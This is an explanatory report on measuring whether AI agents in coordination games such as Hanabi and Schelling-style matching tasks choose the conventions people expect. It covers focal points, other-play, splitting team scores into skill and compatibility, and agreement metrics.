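# Measuring whether coordinating agents choose the conventions people expect

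## What it means for an agent to make the choice people expect

Human-agent coordination means getting a person and an artificial agent to act in ways that fit together, often with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. Several ways of acting may work equally well, but people usually expect one of them. Researchers have mostly judged agents by their joint score with a partner. That score also depends on how well each of them plays, and people can score well with an agent that keeps surprising them. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with the card game Hanabi in which people preferred agents that followed hand-written rules to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), although both kinds scored about the same. To find out whether an agent made the expected choice, researchers need to define "expected"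 and use measures other than the score.

### A dropped phone call

Two people are talking on the phone and the line drops. If both ring back, they get busy signals, and if both wait, nobody calls. They can resume talking only if one rings and the other waits, but either person can be the one who rings. This is a coordination game, in which players gain by making choices that match or fit together, and more than one combination of choices works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists payoffs of 0 for both players if they both ring or both wait. Otherwise the one who rings gets 1, because the call costs money, and the one who waits gets 2. Each would rather the other paid, but would rather pay than not talk, so the payoffs don't determine who should ring.

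Suppose that in one circle of friends, whoever placed a call always rings back if it is cut off. This is a convention, one of several workable ways of coordinating, which people follow because they expect the others to follow it. The philosopher David Lewis developed this account in 1969, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is arguably still the standard view in philosophy. His full definition has five conditions. (1) Everyone in the group conforms to some regularity. (2) Everyone expects everyone else to conform. (3) They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. (4) Each wants everyone to conform, provided that all the others, or all but one, do so. (5) Some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have worked on the same terms. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

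The condition about an alternative makes conventions arbitrary, since the friends could just as well have had the person who was called ring back. Other philosophers have attacked nearly every part of the definition, and Margaret Gilbert's objection bears directly on measurement. She argued that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of its members still send them. If she is right, counting what people do can miss a convention that they still recognise.

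Two strangers whose phone call drops have no convention for who rings back, but they may still coordinate. Both know who placed the call, so "the caller rings back" may occur to both of them. If it does, it is a focal point, an option that people choose when they must coordinate without communicating, because it stands out to them. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Lewis drew on. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two players who win only if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers match, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

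The options that stand out to people may not be the ones language models choose. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the models had to match a partner's answer, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the salient answer often depended on cultural context. Letting one model reason for longer did not help. After reasoning longer, it often settled on a rule such as picking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

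### Training and pairing agents

Developers commonly train cooperative agents by self-play, in which one learning process controls all the players and improves their strategies together. An agent's self-play score is its average score when paired with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is its average when paired with agents it was not trained with. A large drop from self-play to cross-play suggests that the agent relies on conventions that only its training partners share.

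Zero-shot coordination loosely means coordinating with a partner at first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a narrower technical sense, in which agents trained separately by the same method meet once and have no time to adjust to each other. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ad hoc teamplay, where the unfamiliar partner may be a person or an agent trained by any method.

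Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, with three copies of each 1, two of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5. Players see every hand but their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which names a colour or rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. A hint uses one of eight information tokens, and a discard recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that isn't next in its colour's stack, and the third loss ends the game. Each card on the stacks earns a point, for a maximum of 25. Dizdarević and colleagues give 0 to a team that loses all three lives, while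 Hu and colleagues let it keep its points, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Hints are so scarce that players give them extra meaning. If two partners name a card's colour only when the card is playable, then "green" also means "play this". Fukushima and colleagues tested for such extra meaning by calculating, for every card played, the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In games between people on the public site hanab.live, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than that calculation predicted. In simulated games between rule-based agents, the difference was −0.6 points. The human result shows that partners' choices of hints carried information beyond the hints' literal content, though not how much. It does not prove that the players used conventions, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards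 has the same effect. The site's community also publishes a system of conventions, so casual players probably use fewer conventions than the site's players do.

Other-play is a training method that stops an agent from relying on arbitrary choices among equivalent conventions. During training, the agent's partner sees a randomly relabelled version of the game (in Hanabi, the colours are swapped), so a private code such as "blue means discard" fails. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separately trained agents settle on different ones, and strangers who pick at random among the nine average about 0.11 points. Other-play picks the 0.9 lever, the only one that both players can single out. In Hanabi, adding other-play to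 a strong self-play method left the self-play score at about 24 and raised the cross-play score, which measures how well separately trained agents play together, from 2.5 to 15.3. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Off-belief learning limits how far an agent reads hidden conventions into its partner's moves. The agent interprets all past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, and assumes that future moves will come from the policy it is now learning. At level 1 the fixed policy is random. A random player's hint of "green" reveals that the card is green and almost nothing else, so the agent learns to give and use such facts without inferring that the card is playable. Level 2 uses the level-1 agent as its fixed policy, level 3 uses level 2, and each step allows a little more inference. *Off-Belief Learning*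 (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) proves that a given starting policy leads to a single result, so separate training runs should in principle agree. Its agents scored 20.92 points in self-play without conventions. Unlike other-play, off-belief learning doesn't need to be told the symmetries of the game, and the conventions it blocks are not limited to those that exploit them.

Both methods help agents agree with one another, but not necessarily with people. The technical version of zero-shot coordination excludes the labels that focal points depend on. If the levers were numbered, people might well meet at lever 1, but a player in the technical setting may not use the numbers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, call good performance in that setting necessary but insufficient for coordinating with people. In their experiment, one player shows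 a card as a hint, and the other guesses which of its own cards is the target. Separately trained agents with one kind of neural network fell into two groups. One group hinted with the card most similar to the target, a strategy that people find natural. The other hinted with a card that had nothing in common with the target. Agents coordinated almost perfectly within their own group but scored close to zero with the other. If every training run had produced agents of the second kind, their cross-play scores would have looked excellent even though their convention was not the one people find natural.

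### Three senses of "expected"

In one sense, an agent does what people expect when it makes the modal human choice, the option that more people choose than any other in a given situation. That choice depends on which people one asks. The hanab.live games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected follow the H-Group conventions, which regular players learn, whereas the club members in the other-play experiment knew Hanabi but were not experts. The modal choice also depends on what people are trying to do. In the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, some participants had only to pick an answer, some had to guess a partner's answer and some had to coordinate with a partner. Aharon and colleagues report that in Amsterdam, people asked to coordinate favoured a different kind of option from people asked to pick or guess. The relevant modal choice for coordination is therefore the one people make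 when they are trying to match.

A prior expectation is what a person expects an agent to do, formed before they see it act. It may differ from what that person would do in the agent's place. Someone who always rings back after a dropped call might assume that an automated booking line won't. Records of human behaviour cannot establish what people expect of an agent, because they contain what people did, not what they believed a machine would do.

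A learned expectation is what a person expects an agent to do after watching or playing with it. It concerns what the person learns about the agent, whereas work on adaptation usually concerns whether the agent can learn about its partner. An agent with odd habits can still meet learned expectations if the habits are regular and simple enough to pick up. After playing with an other-play agent in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues noted that it tended to use colour hints to mean "save this card", or to narrow the possibilities before a rank hint. Experienced players do not typically play this way, but the researchers found it easy to understand. They had built the agent, however, and a newcomer might need longer.

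### Heads or tails

A simple game shows how these senses differ. A person and an agent each name heads or tails without communicating, and they win if they match. Suppose 80% of people say heads (a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple). One agent always plays heads, another always plays tails, and a third tosses a fair coin each round. Suppose also that people keep their first answer for three rounds, then switch to the agent's answer if it has stayed the same.

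| Agent | Chance of a match in round 1 | Chance of a match from round 4 | Average matches in 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 80% | 100% | 9.4 |
| Always tails | 20% | 100% | 7.6 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |

In the first round, the tails agent fails to match four people in five, which is worse than the coin-tosser does. After a few rounds, anyone can predict it perfectly, and if the game lasts five rounds or more, it gets more total matches than the coin-tosser. People can never predict the coin-tosser's next move, even if they work out that it is tossing a coin.

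The heads agent and the tails agent do equally well in self-play, because each matches a copy of itself every time. Comparing their choices with the modal human choice distinguishes them. Prior expectations are harder to infer from the example. People who get the same description of all three agents must expect the same of each before seeing them act, and the 80% figure doesn't show what they expect. They might expect heads because they would say heads, or they might think that a computer program picks at random. In the second case, the heads agent makes the modal human choice without fulfilling any prior expectation.

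### Five measures

Researchers have five main ways to judge whether an agent made the expected choice. The team score doesn't directly measure any of the three senses of "expected". At a first meeting, it rises when the agent's choices fit what its partner does, and over repeated games it also reflects what the partner has learned about the agent. Agreement with the most common human choice in one-shot games measures the modal human choice in a setting simple enough for researchers to count answers. Agreement with human moves in longer games measures the same sense when earlier moves form part of the situation. For example, Dizdarević and colleagues have agents predict the moves in recorded human games and score them by cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the move actually made. They note that an agent can play compatibly with people and still predict their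 moves inaccurately.

Researchers can measure prior expectation by asking people to predict the agent's moves before play, and learned expectation by asking them afterwards. In a related test, people infer from a move what the agent intends, which measures legibility rather than predictability. Questionnaire ratings are mostly collected after play, so they concern learned expectation, but they record how well people feel they can predict the agent, and people may feel they are learning to predict an agent even when its moves are random.

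## Why team score mixes compatibility with skill

A person and an agent may score badly together because the agent plays badly, because the person does, or because they follow different conventions. The joint score alone doesn't show which. A simple model separates these causes in theory and shows what an experiment must include to separate them in practice.

### Splitting a score into parts

Write the average score of agent i with partner j as

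S(i, j) = m + a(i) + p(j) + c(i, j)

Here m is the mean score over all pairs, a(i) is how far agent i's teams usually score above or below that mean, and p(j) is the same for partner j. The last term, c(i, j), is the interaction, which is what remains of the pair's score after subtracting the other three terms. It is the part of the score that represents compatibility. Suppose the mean is 15, the agent usually raises the score by 3 points, and the partner usually lowers it by 1. The first three terms add up to 17. If the pair averages 13, the interaction is −4, and a likely reason is that their conventions clash.

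Psychologists split ratings in the same way. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s to describe how members of a group respond to one another. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* illustrates the model with group members rating how much they like each other. Ann's rating of Bob is the average of all ratings, plus how much Ann tends to like people, plus how much people tend to like Bob, plus Ann's particular liking for Bob. In *Mathematics of the SRM*, Kenny describes this last part as the interaction of the two people. He treats both people as samples from a population and asks how much each effect varies. Researchers who compare agents can also treat the people as a sample, but they want a value for each particular agent.

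A single game is not enough to estimate an interaction, because the remainder also includes the luck of the deck. *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* makes the same point about ratings within families, where separating a relationship effect from measurement error requires at least two observations of each relationship.

### When people are the only partners

Each player must also meet several partners. According to *ARRMA*, a paper on a related model of behaviour in pairs, data from two people who respond only to each other are not enough to estimate the components. One design that works has members of one group interact only with members of another. Many human-agent experiments use this design, with agents as one group and people as the other.

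This design still cannot separate an agent's skill from its average compatibility with people. Suppose everyone who plays with agent A loses 3 points because they find its conventions awkward. A researcher who sees only the scores could describe A as a skilled agent (a = +5) that people find awkward (c = −3 with each of them), or as a less skilled agent (a = +2) that suits people as well as the average agent does (c = 0). Both descriptions predict the same score with every person. In general, adding any number to a(i) and subtracting it from all of that agent's interactions leaves every predicted score unchanged, so recruiting more people doesn't help. Statistical software still reports an agent effect, typically by requiring each agent's interactions to average zero. This constraint counts A's average compatibility with people as skill, without any evidence that it is.

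Data from people alone can answer narrower questions. They can show that agent A suits Ann better than it suits Bob, given how each does with other agents. If the same people play with several agents, the data can also show that a difference between agents doesn't come from the people. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played Hanabi with one of three agents. Judged only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three (38–41%). But people's plays actually failed 14.4% of the time with the best agent and 34.4% with Outer, the only one that doesn't choose hints by reasoning about intent. The gap with Outer remained when the researchers compared each participant's games with different agents, so differences in people's ability don't explain it. The comparison can't show whether Outer gives less useful hints or gives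 them by a convention people don't share.

When people can also do the task alone, their solo work provides a reference. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's solo ability and their ability to work with an AI. The two were statistically distinct, by about five standard errors on a measure of predictive fit. But nobody can play Hanabi alone, so the reference has to come from play with another partner.

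### Subtracting the self-play score

The most convenient reference partner is a copy of the agent, since the two share all their conventions. Suppose agent A averages 24 points with its copy and 15 with people, while agent B averages 17 with its copy and 15 with people. They have the same team score with people, but A's score drops 9 points from self-play, while B's drops only 2. A seems to be a strong player with conventions that people don't share, and B a weaker player whose conventions suit them better. A developer would therefore work on A's conventions and B's skill.

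The shortfall still partly reflects skill, because an agent's skill counts twice in self-play, where it fills both seats, but only once with a person. If an agent contributes equally in either seat, and A and B fit their own copies equally well, then the 7-point gap between their self-play scores means that A's skill is 3.5 points higher than B's. Since they tie with people, A's compatibility with people must be 3.5 points lower. Their shortfalls differ by 7 points, twice the difference in compatibility.

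In this example the shortfall at least ranks the agents correctly, but it won't always. Imagine an agent C that averages 24 with its copy and 18.5 with people. It has the same 3.5-point advantage in skill over B, and that accounts for its whole lead over B with people, so the two are equally compatible with people. Yet C's shortfall is 5.5 and B's is 2, because a more skilled agent's score can fall further when a weaker partner replaces its copy.

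The team score also depends on the people's skill. If beginners forget hints and discard cards they should keep, an agent that follows exactly their conventions will still score lower with them than with a copy of itself. This shortfall is comparable between two experiments only if the people in them play about equally well.

Hanabi's scoring also makes both skill and compatibility harder to measure. Not every deck allows the maximum score of 25, as Dizdarević and colleagues note, so strong agents' averages cluster just below it. Hu and colleagues compared four training methods whose average self-play scores ranged only from 23.93 to 24.09, while their cross-play scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07. Agents with such similar self-play scores may still differ in skill. An agent that averages only 2 points with its copy cannot have a shortfall above 2, however strange its conventions are.

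Two teams can swap ranks depending on whether a team that loses its third life keeps its points (partial scoring) or gets 0 (strict scoring). Suppose one team scores 14 in each of ten games and never loses all its lives. Another scores 20 in six games and loses its third life with 15 points in the other four. Partial scoring gives the first team an average of 14 and the second 18, while strict scoring gives them 14 and 12. With strict scoring, a team can lose 20 points by misunderstanding one hint late in a good game, so its average depends heavily on a few errors.

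### A human test of other-play

In 2020, Hu and colleagues had 20 board-game club members each play one game of Hanabi with the other-play agent and one with the self-play agent, without telling them anything about either agent's strategy or training. Because Hanabi decks vary a great deal in difficulty, two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The researchers also alternated which agent came first, so that neither would benefit more from what people learned in their first game.

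The agents looked almost equally strong with partners of their own type. The self-play agent scored 23.99 with its copy, and other-play agents trained like the one in the test averaged 24.06. With people, the other-play agent scored 15.75 and the self-play agent 9.15, a large gap compared with the standard errors of 1.23 and 1.18. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. If the agents were equally good with people, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

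Because the self-play scores are nearly equal, the agents' own skill mostly cancels out of the comparison. The shortfalls are about 8.3 and 14.8, and they differ by almost as much as the raw scores do. Few comparisons involve self-play scores this close. Those scores gave no reason to prefer either agent, yet people did far better with one of them.

The result doesn't show how much of the difference came from conventions. A self-play agent gets little practice with partners who make human mistakes, so it may recover badly from them. The additive model counts this poor recovery as interaction, along with any clash of conventions, because it appears when the agent plays with people but not with its copy. The test also compared two finished agents rather than two training methods that differed only in other-play. The researchers took the self-play agent from a public repository and picked the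 other from their own new training runs.

The averages also depend on the scoring rule, which let teams keep their points after losing their third life. This happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. If those games had counted as 0, the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75, even with perfect scores in every other game. The other-play agent would probably still have scored higher, but its average would look much less like competent play than 15.75 does.

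### Other reference partners

Researchers more often subtract the cross-play score from the self-play score, because this requires no human players. Using this gap to judge compatibility with people assumes that the unfamiliar programs resemble people in the relevant way. That assumption failed badly for the self-play agent in the 2020 test. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training, which was 3 points below its self-play score, but its score with people was almost 15 points below its self-play score.

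The gap also depends on which agents a researcher chooses. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had a large pool of Hanabi agents play one another, then tested some of them with people. The final score only weakly predicted people's preferences. The table gives five agents' average scores when each was paired with a copy of itself, with agents trained by the same method, and with a mixed pool of agents built by other methods.

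| Agent | With a copy | Same method | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| RandomBot (random legal moves) | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

The level-4 agent loses almost nothing with agents trained by its own method but more than 10 points with the mixed pool. RandomBot has the smallest gap between its score with a copy of itself and its score with the mixed pool, because it plays so badly with its copy that other partners can only raise its score. SmartBot has the largest gap in the table. It uses common human conventions, but most of the pool consists of agents trained by reinforcement learning, so its low score there is weak evidence of how it would do with people.

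A program that imitates people might be a better stand-in. In their work on off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues tested other-play agents in three-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.98 points in self-play, 17.36 with separately trained agents of the same kind and 12.18 in teams that included a bot imitating people. Again, the score dropped less with other trained agents than with the more human-like partner. Some of the extra drop may come from the bot's own weak play, since programs that only imitate people often play poorly in situations that are rare in the records of human play.

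A best response is the strategy that scores highest with a given partner. To account for weak partners, *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent's score with each partner by the score of an approximate best response to that partner. If no agent can score more than 10 points with a weak partner, an agent that scores 8 with it gets 0.8. An agent that scores 12 with a partner capable of 20 gets only 0.6, even though its raw score is higher.

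To produce the partners, Wang and colleagues train programs that get extra reward for particular events in the game, and train a best response to each. They keep a set of partners whose best responses differ, and add half-trained versions of them to vary the skill level. The final figure averages the middle half of the ratios. In Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen, the researchers compared the measure's ranking of five training methods with the ranking from games with people. The rank correlation was 0.9 in one kitchen and 1.0 in the other. When they used ordinary self-play agents as partners, the correlations were 0.7 and 0.1. Five methods in two kitchens is a small sample. Since the human ranking was itself based on scores, the agreement shows that the measure can predict team score with people but does not show that it isolates compatibility.

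Dividing by a best response showed that the agents came less close to the best possible result with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw scores can hide this because an expert partner raises the joint score even when the agent makes poor use of it. The correction is reliable only if the approximate best response is nearly as good as a real one and the invented partners behave like those the agent will meet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward-based partners may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet.

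If the partners are people, the scores of human pairs can serve as the baseline. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.37 points, with a median of 24. These games come from hanab.live's regular players, so they would be the wrong baseline for the non-expert club members in the 2020 test. They may also overstate how well the regular players score, because the lowest score is 13 and a lost game would count as 0, so the sample seems to contain no lost games. Even with a well-chosen group, comparing an agent with the person it replaces assumes that the two are equally skilled.

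Combining the human baseline with the self-play score removes that assumption. The agent's skill counts twice in self-play, human skill counts twice in a human pair, and each counts once in a mixed team. In the additive model, the midpoint between the self-play and human-pair scores therefore includes as much skill as the mixed team's score, so the difference between that midpoint and the mixed team's score reflects only compatibility. In the example of agents A and B, suppose human pairs average 18 points and a best response to these people averages 20.

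| Comparison | Agent A | Agent B | Whose skill still affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play score minus score with people | 9 | 2 | The agent's and the people's |
| Score with people divided by best-response score | 0.75 | 0.75 | The agent's |
| Human-pair score minus score with people | 3 | 3 | The agent's and the people's |
| Midpoint minus score with people | 6 | 2.5 | Nobody's, if skill simply adds up |

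Only the comparisons that include self-play distinguish A from B, because the best-response and human-pair scores depend only on the people and are the same for both agents. The midpoint gives the 3.5-point difference in compatibility worked out earlier, but it assumes that agents fit their own copies about equally well and that skill adds up point by point. Skill doesn't add up that neatly near Hanabi's maximum score, or when one careless player can lose all three lives.

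Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed a procedure that controls for teammates' ability without estimating it. To compare two agents, a researcher draws a task and a team from a pool, and accepts the team only if its expected score reaches a set minimum. She then replaces one randomly chosen member with each of the two agents in turn, and adds each resulting score to that agent's total. After many rounds, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

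Both agents get the same tasks and teammates, so neither has the advantage of easier tasks or stronger partners. The minimum also ensures that the teammates can succeed with at least some partners, so a low score isn't simply the result of incapable teammates. But subtracting one agent's total from the other's cancels only the mean and the partner effects. Each agent's skill remains mixed with its average compatibility with the pool. This suits Stone and colleagues' purpose, because they want to know which agent is more useful to a team, and a useful teammate needs both skill and compatibility. If the pool consists of people, A and B still tie.

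### When people learn the agent's conventions

The model also treats compatibility as fixed, but people learn. Suppose A's teams average 10 points in their first five games and 20 in the next five, because A's partners misread its hints at first and work out what they mean with practice. B's teams average 15 throughout. Both agents average 15 over ten games, which hides A's early mismatch. A score taken only from the last five games would make A look like the agent that does what people expect, even though its partners learned to expect its convention only by playing with it.

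Reporting scores game by game makes the recovery visible, but scores may also rise because people are getting better at Hanabi or getting used to the interface. One way to check is to switch them, after the tenth game, to an agent of similar skill with different conventions. Their score should fall if they have learned A's particular conventions, whereas most of the gain should remain if they have simply become better players.

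Single-game tests such as the one in 2020 limit this learning without ruling it out. The released two-player games last about 65 turns on average, long enough for a player to notice that a partner uses colour hints in an odd way. In larger datasets, some players can have had much more practice than others. In the human-agent games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, the median participant played 2 games, but two of the 228 participants made 53% of all the human plays. A figure pooled over plays therefore depends heavily on two people who had far more chance to learn how the agents behave.

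Dizdarević and colleagues use human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play, and keep their parameters fixed during testing. A proxy can respond to an unexpected move later in the same game, because it takes the game's history into account, but it starts the next game with no memory of the agent. A score averaged over 1,000 such games is therefore an average of 1,000 first meetings, which no human volunteer could provide. However, the score doesn't identify agents whose odd habits people would learn in an afternoon.

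A team's score is harder to interpret when the agent learns too. Stone and colleagues point out that if a teammate plays a fixed strategy, the agent only has to learn that strategy and respond as well as possible, but the analysis becomes intricate when the teammate may also adapt. The score may then rise because the person moved towards the agent's convention, because the agent moved towards the person's, or because they settled on one that neither started with. Researchers have to look at each player's choices to tell these explanations apart.

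## Agreement with the most common human choice in one-shot games

When two players make a single choice at the same moment, researchers have little to measure except the choice itself. Suppose each player names one of several options, and both get 1 point if they name the same one and 0 otherwise. Every match earns the same score, so no option is inherently better than another, and planning ahead or remembering hints doesn't help. Neither player can adapt, because the game ends before either sees the other's choice. In Hanabi, the average team score reflects both skill and compatibility, but here it is just the probability that the two choices match.

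These games still take some skill, because a player has to notice whatever makes an option stand out. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, illustrate this with an idea from the economist Michael Bacharach. People who must all choose the same brick out of eight will easily notice the colours, but they may miss that one brick is made of a different material. An agent that notices too little, or much more than people do, may choose the wrong brick.

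Because neither player in these games sees the other's choice, researchers can also collect people's answers once and compare any number of agents with them later. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, experiments have repeatedly shown that salient labels are very effective at helping people coordinate when all the ways of coordinating have the same payoff.

### Four ways to count agreement

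Suppose 50 people answer a question with three options, and 25 choose A, 15 choose B and 10 choose C. Modal agreement is how often an agent chooses the most common human answer, which here is A. It is easy to compute, but it gives an agent no more credit for choosing B than for choosing C, even though B matches more people.

The match rate takes every option into account. It is the probability that the agent and a randomly drawn person choose the same option:

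match rate = sum over options k of q(k) × p(k)

Here q(k) is how often the agent chooses option k, and p(k) is the share of people who choose it. If 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, an agent that always chooses A has a match rate of 1 × 0.5, or 50%. An agent that copies the human distribution has a match rate of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%.

No agent can do better than 50% on this question. The match rate is a weighted average of the human shares, so it can't exceed the share of the most common human choice. In the earlier heads-or-tails example, this maximum was 80%. Researchers should report the maximum with the match rate, because a match rate of 45% is poor if 90% of people agree on an answer but close to the maximum if only 46% do.

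The coordination index describes how well the members of one group match each other. It is the probability that two different members, drawn at random, chose the same option. If m(k) of the n members chose option k, then

index = sum over options k of m(k) × (m(k) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

For the 50 people, the index is (25 × 24 + 15 × 14 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49), or 0.367. The copying agent's 38% is slightly higher because the index doesn't count a person as matching themselves. Researchers often multiply the index by the number of options, so that random answers give about 1 and complete agreement gives the number of options. Here the normalised index is 1.10.

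The table compares five agents on this question. The last column gives the share of each agent's answers that would have to change to match the human split.

| Agent | Modal agreement | Match rate with people | Index among its own answers | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Copies the human split | 50% | 38% | 0.38 | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 17% |
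| Always B | 0% | 30% | 1.00 | 70% |
| Always C | 0% | 20% | 1.00 | 80% |

Resembling people and coordinating with them are different goals. The copying agent behaves exactly like the group, so it matches people as often as they match each other, which is less often than the agent that always chooses A. Even the random agent resembles people more closely than "always A" does, but it matches far fewer of them. A developer should therefore copy the distribution to build a stand-in for human partners, but choose the mode to build a good partner for people.

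As in the heads-or-tails example, agents that agree perfectly with themselves can differ widely in how often they match people. The match rates of "always A", "always B" and "always C" range from 50% down to 20%.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

In 1994, the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked two groups open questions such as "Choose a year" and "Choose a mountain". According to Zuckerman and colleagues, one group tried to match a partner's answers, while the other had no incentive to match. The first group's answers matched significantly more often.

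In a second experiment, players assigned circles on a board to one of two squares and tried to make the same assignments as their partner. Mehta and her co-authors concluded that players used three rules, which they called closeness, accession and equality, though Zuckerman and colleagues' analysis found that accession had little effect. Mehta later interviewed people who had played coordination games. Most said they tried to imagine what their partner was thinking, drew on a shared culture and followed some rule.

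*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, which used separate instructions to pick, to guess and to coordinate.

One Nottingham question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. Aharon and colleagues report a normalised index, with a maximum of 5, of 1.46 when people picked, 3.58 when they guessed and 4.33 when they coordinated. With around 50 participants, an index of 4.33 implies that about 93% of the coordinators chose the same option, which was money. When people picked, no option can have had much more than 49%. An agent that always answers "money" would therefore seem almost perfect or mediocre depending on which instruction produced the human data.

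In Nottingham, the index averaged 1.20 for picking, 1.98 for guessing and 2.18 for coordinating across the city's 14 questions, so most of the rise came with guessing. In Amsterdam, the averages across its 14 questions were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85, so most of the rise came when people tried to coordinate.

This difference matters for the two theories that Bardsley and colleagues were testing. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players coordinate because they share beliefs about which options people are inclined to choose before they reason about the game. Such a player starts from what a partner would pick, much as a guesser does. According to team reasoning, players look for the choice that would work best if both reasoned the same way, which could be an option few people would pick. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy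 theory. In the Amsterdam answers, as Aharon and colleagues classify them, pickers and guessers leaned towards extreme options, while coordinators shifted towards the one option that lacked a property the others shared.

An agent that has learned what people like to pick may do well with guessers and badly with coordinators. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) notes that researchers have not firmly established how people find focal points, so a developer can't safely replace data from coordinators with a theory of how they reason.

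### Which people, and which wording

Small changes in a question can change the most common answer. Thomas Schelling found that 36 of 42 people chose heads when they had to match a partner on "heads or tails". Zuckerman and colleagues included this question in several questionnaires. When it read "Heads or Tails?", 23 people chose heads and 7 chose tails. When it read "Tails or Heads?", 13 chose heads and 16 chose tails. An agent that always chooses heads would match 77% of the first group and 45% of the second. The order clearly mattered, although the second group is too small to show that tails was the more popular answer.

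Schelling also asked 41 people to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid. Of these, 24 ticked the upper-left corner, and all but three chose a square on the diagonal running down from it. When Zuckerman and colleagues repeated the task with 81 students who write from right to left, 40 ticked the upper-left corner and 32 ticked the upper-right. An agent that always ticks the upper-right corner has no modal agreement with either group, even though it would match 40% of the students and at most 7% of Schelling's group. The most students any single choice could match is 49%.

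A shared profession can have a similar effect. In a pilot, 14 computer science graduate students chose among piles of money on a grid, trying to match someone else in the class. They tended to choose piles in the same row or column as the starting square, even when another pile was fewer moves away. Several explained that they worked in robotics, where turning a robot is best avoided, and that they knew their partner came from the same class. A benchmark built from their answers would have rewarded an agent for its knowledge of robotics.

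### Predicting people's choices from focal features

An agent has to predict the most common human choice to coordinate with people on questions it has not seen before. Zuckerman and colleagues trained programs to do this by describing each option with four properties that make options stand out: centrality (being in the middle), extremeness (being the largest or smallest), firstness (coming first or nearest), and singularity (differing from the rest).

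They illustrate the properties with the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13. The number 100 is in the middle, is the largest and is the only one with three digits, so it scores 3. The number 15 comes first and is one of only two odd numbers, so it scores 2. The numbers 8 and 13 also score 2, and 18 scores 0. An agent that just counts the properties would choose 100. A learning agent instead uses human answers to work out how much each property matters in a particular kind of game.

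The researchers tested the method on three games. In the first, more than 275 visitors to a website chose one of three identical piles of money on a coloured grid, which produced about 3,000 answers. In the second, 82 students chose one of five election candidates, described by sex, age, height and profession. In the third, 78 students chose one of seven shapes in a row. A computer generated the piles, candidates and shapes at random. The researchers trained a neural network and a decision tree on two-thirds of the answers to each game and tested them on the rest.

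Programs trained on a raw description of each game did only about 5–10% better than random guessing. Training on the four properties instead raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for the piles, 22 for the candidates and 18 for the shapes. Where the properties made one pile stand out most clearly, the trained agent chose the same pile as the person 78% of the time.

The researchers also tried harder or altered versions of two of the games:

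| Game | Options | Trained on raw description | Four properties, no training | Four properties, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piles of money, new grid shape and textures | 3 | about 33% | about 45% | about 62% |
| Meeting place on a three-by-three grid | 8 | 16% | – | 34% |
| Row of shapes of varying length | 3 to 7 | 37% | 38% | 49% |

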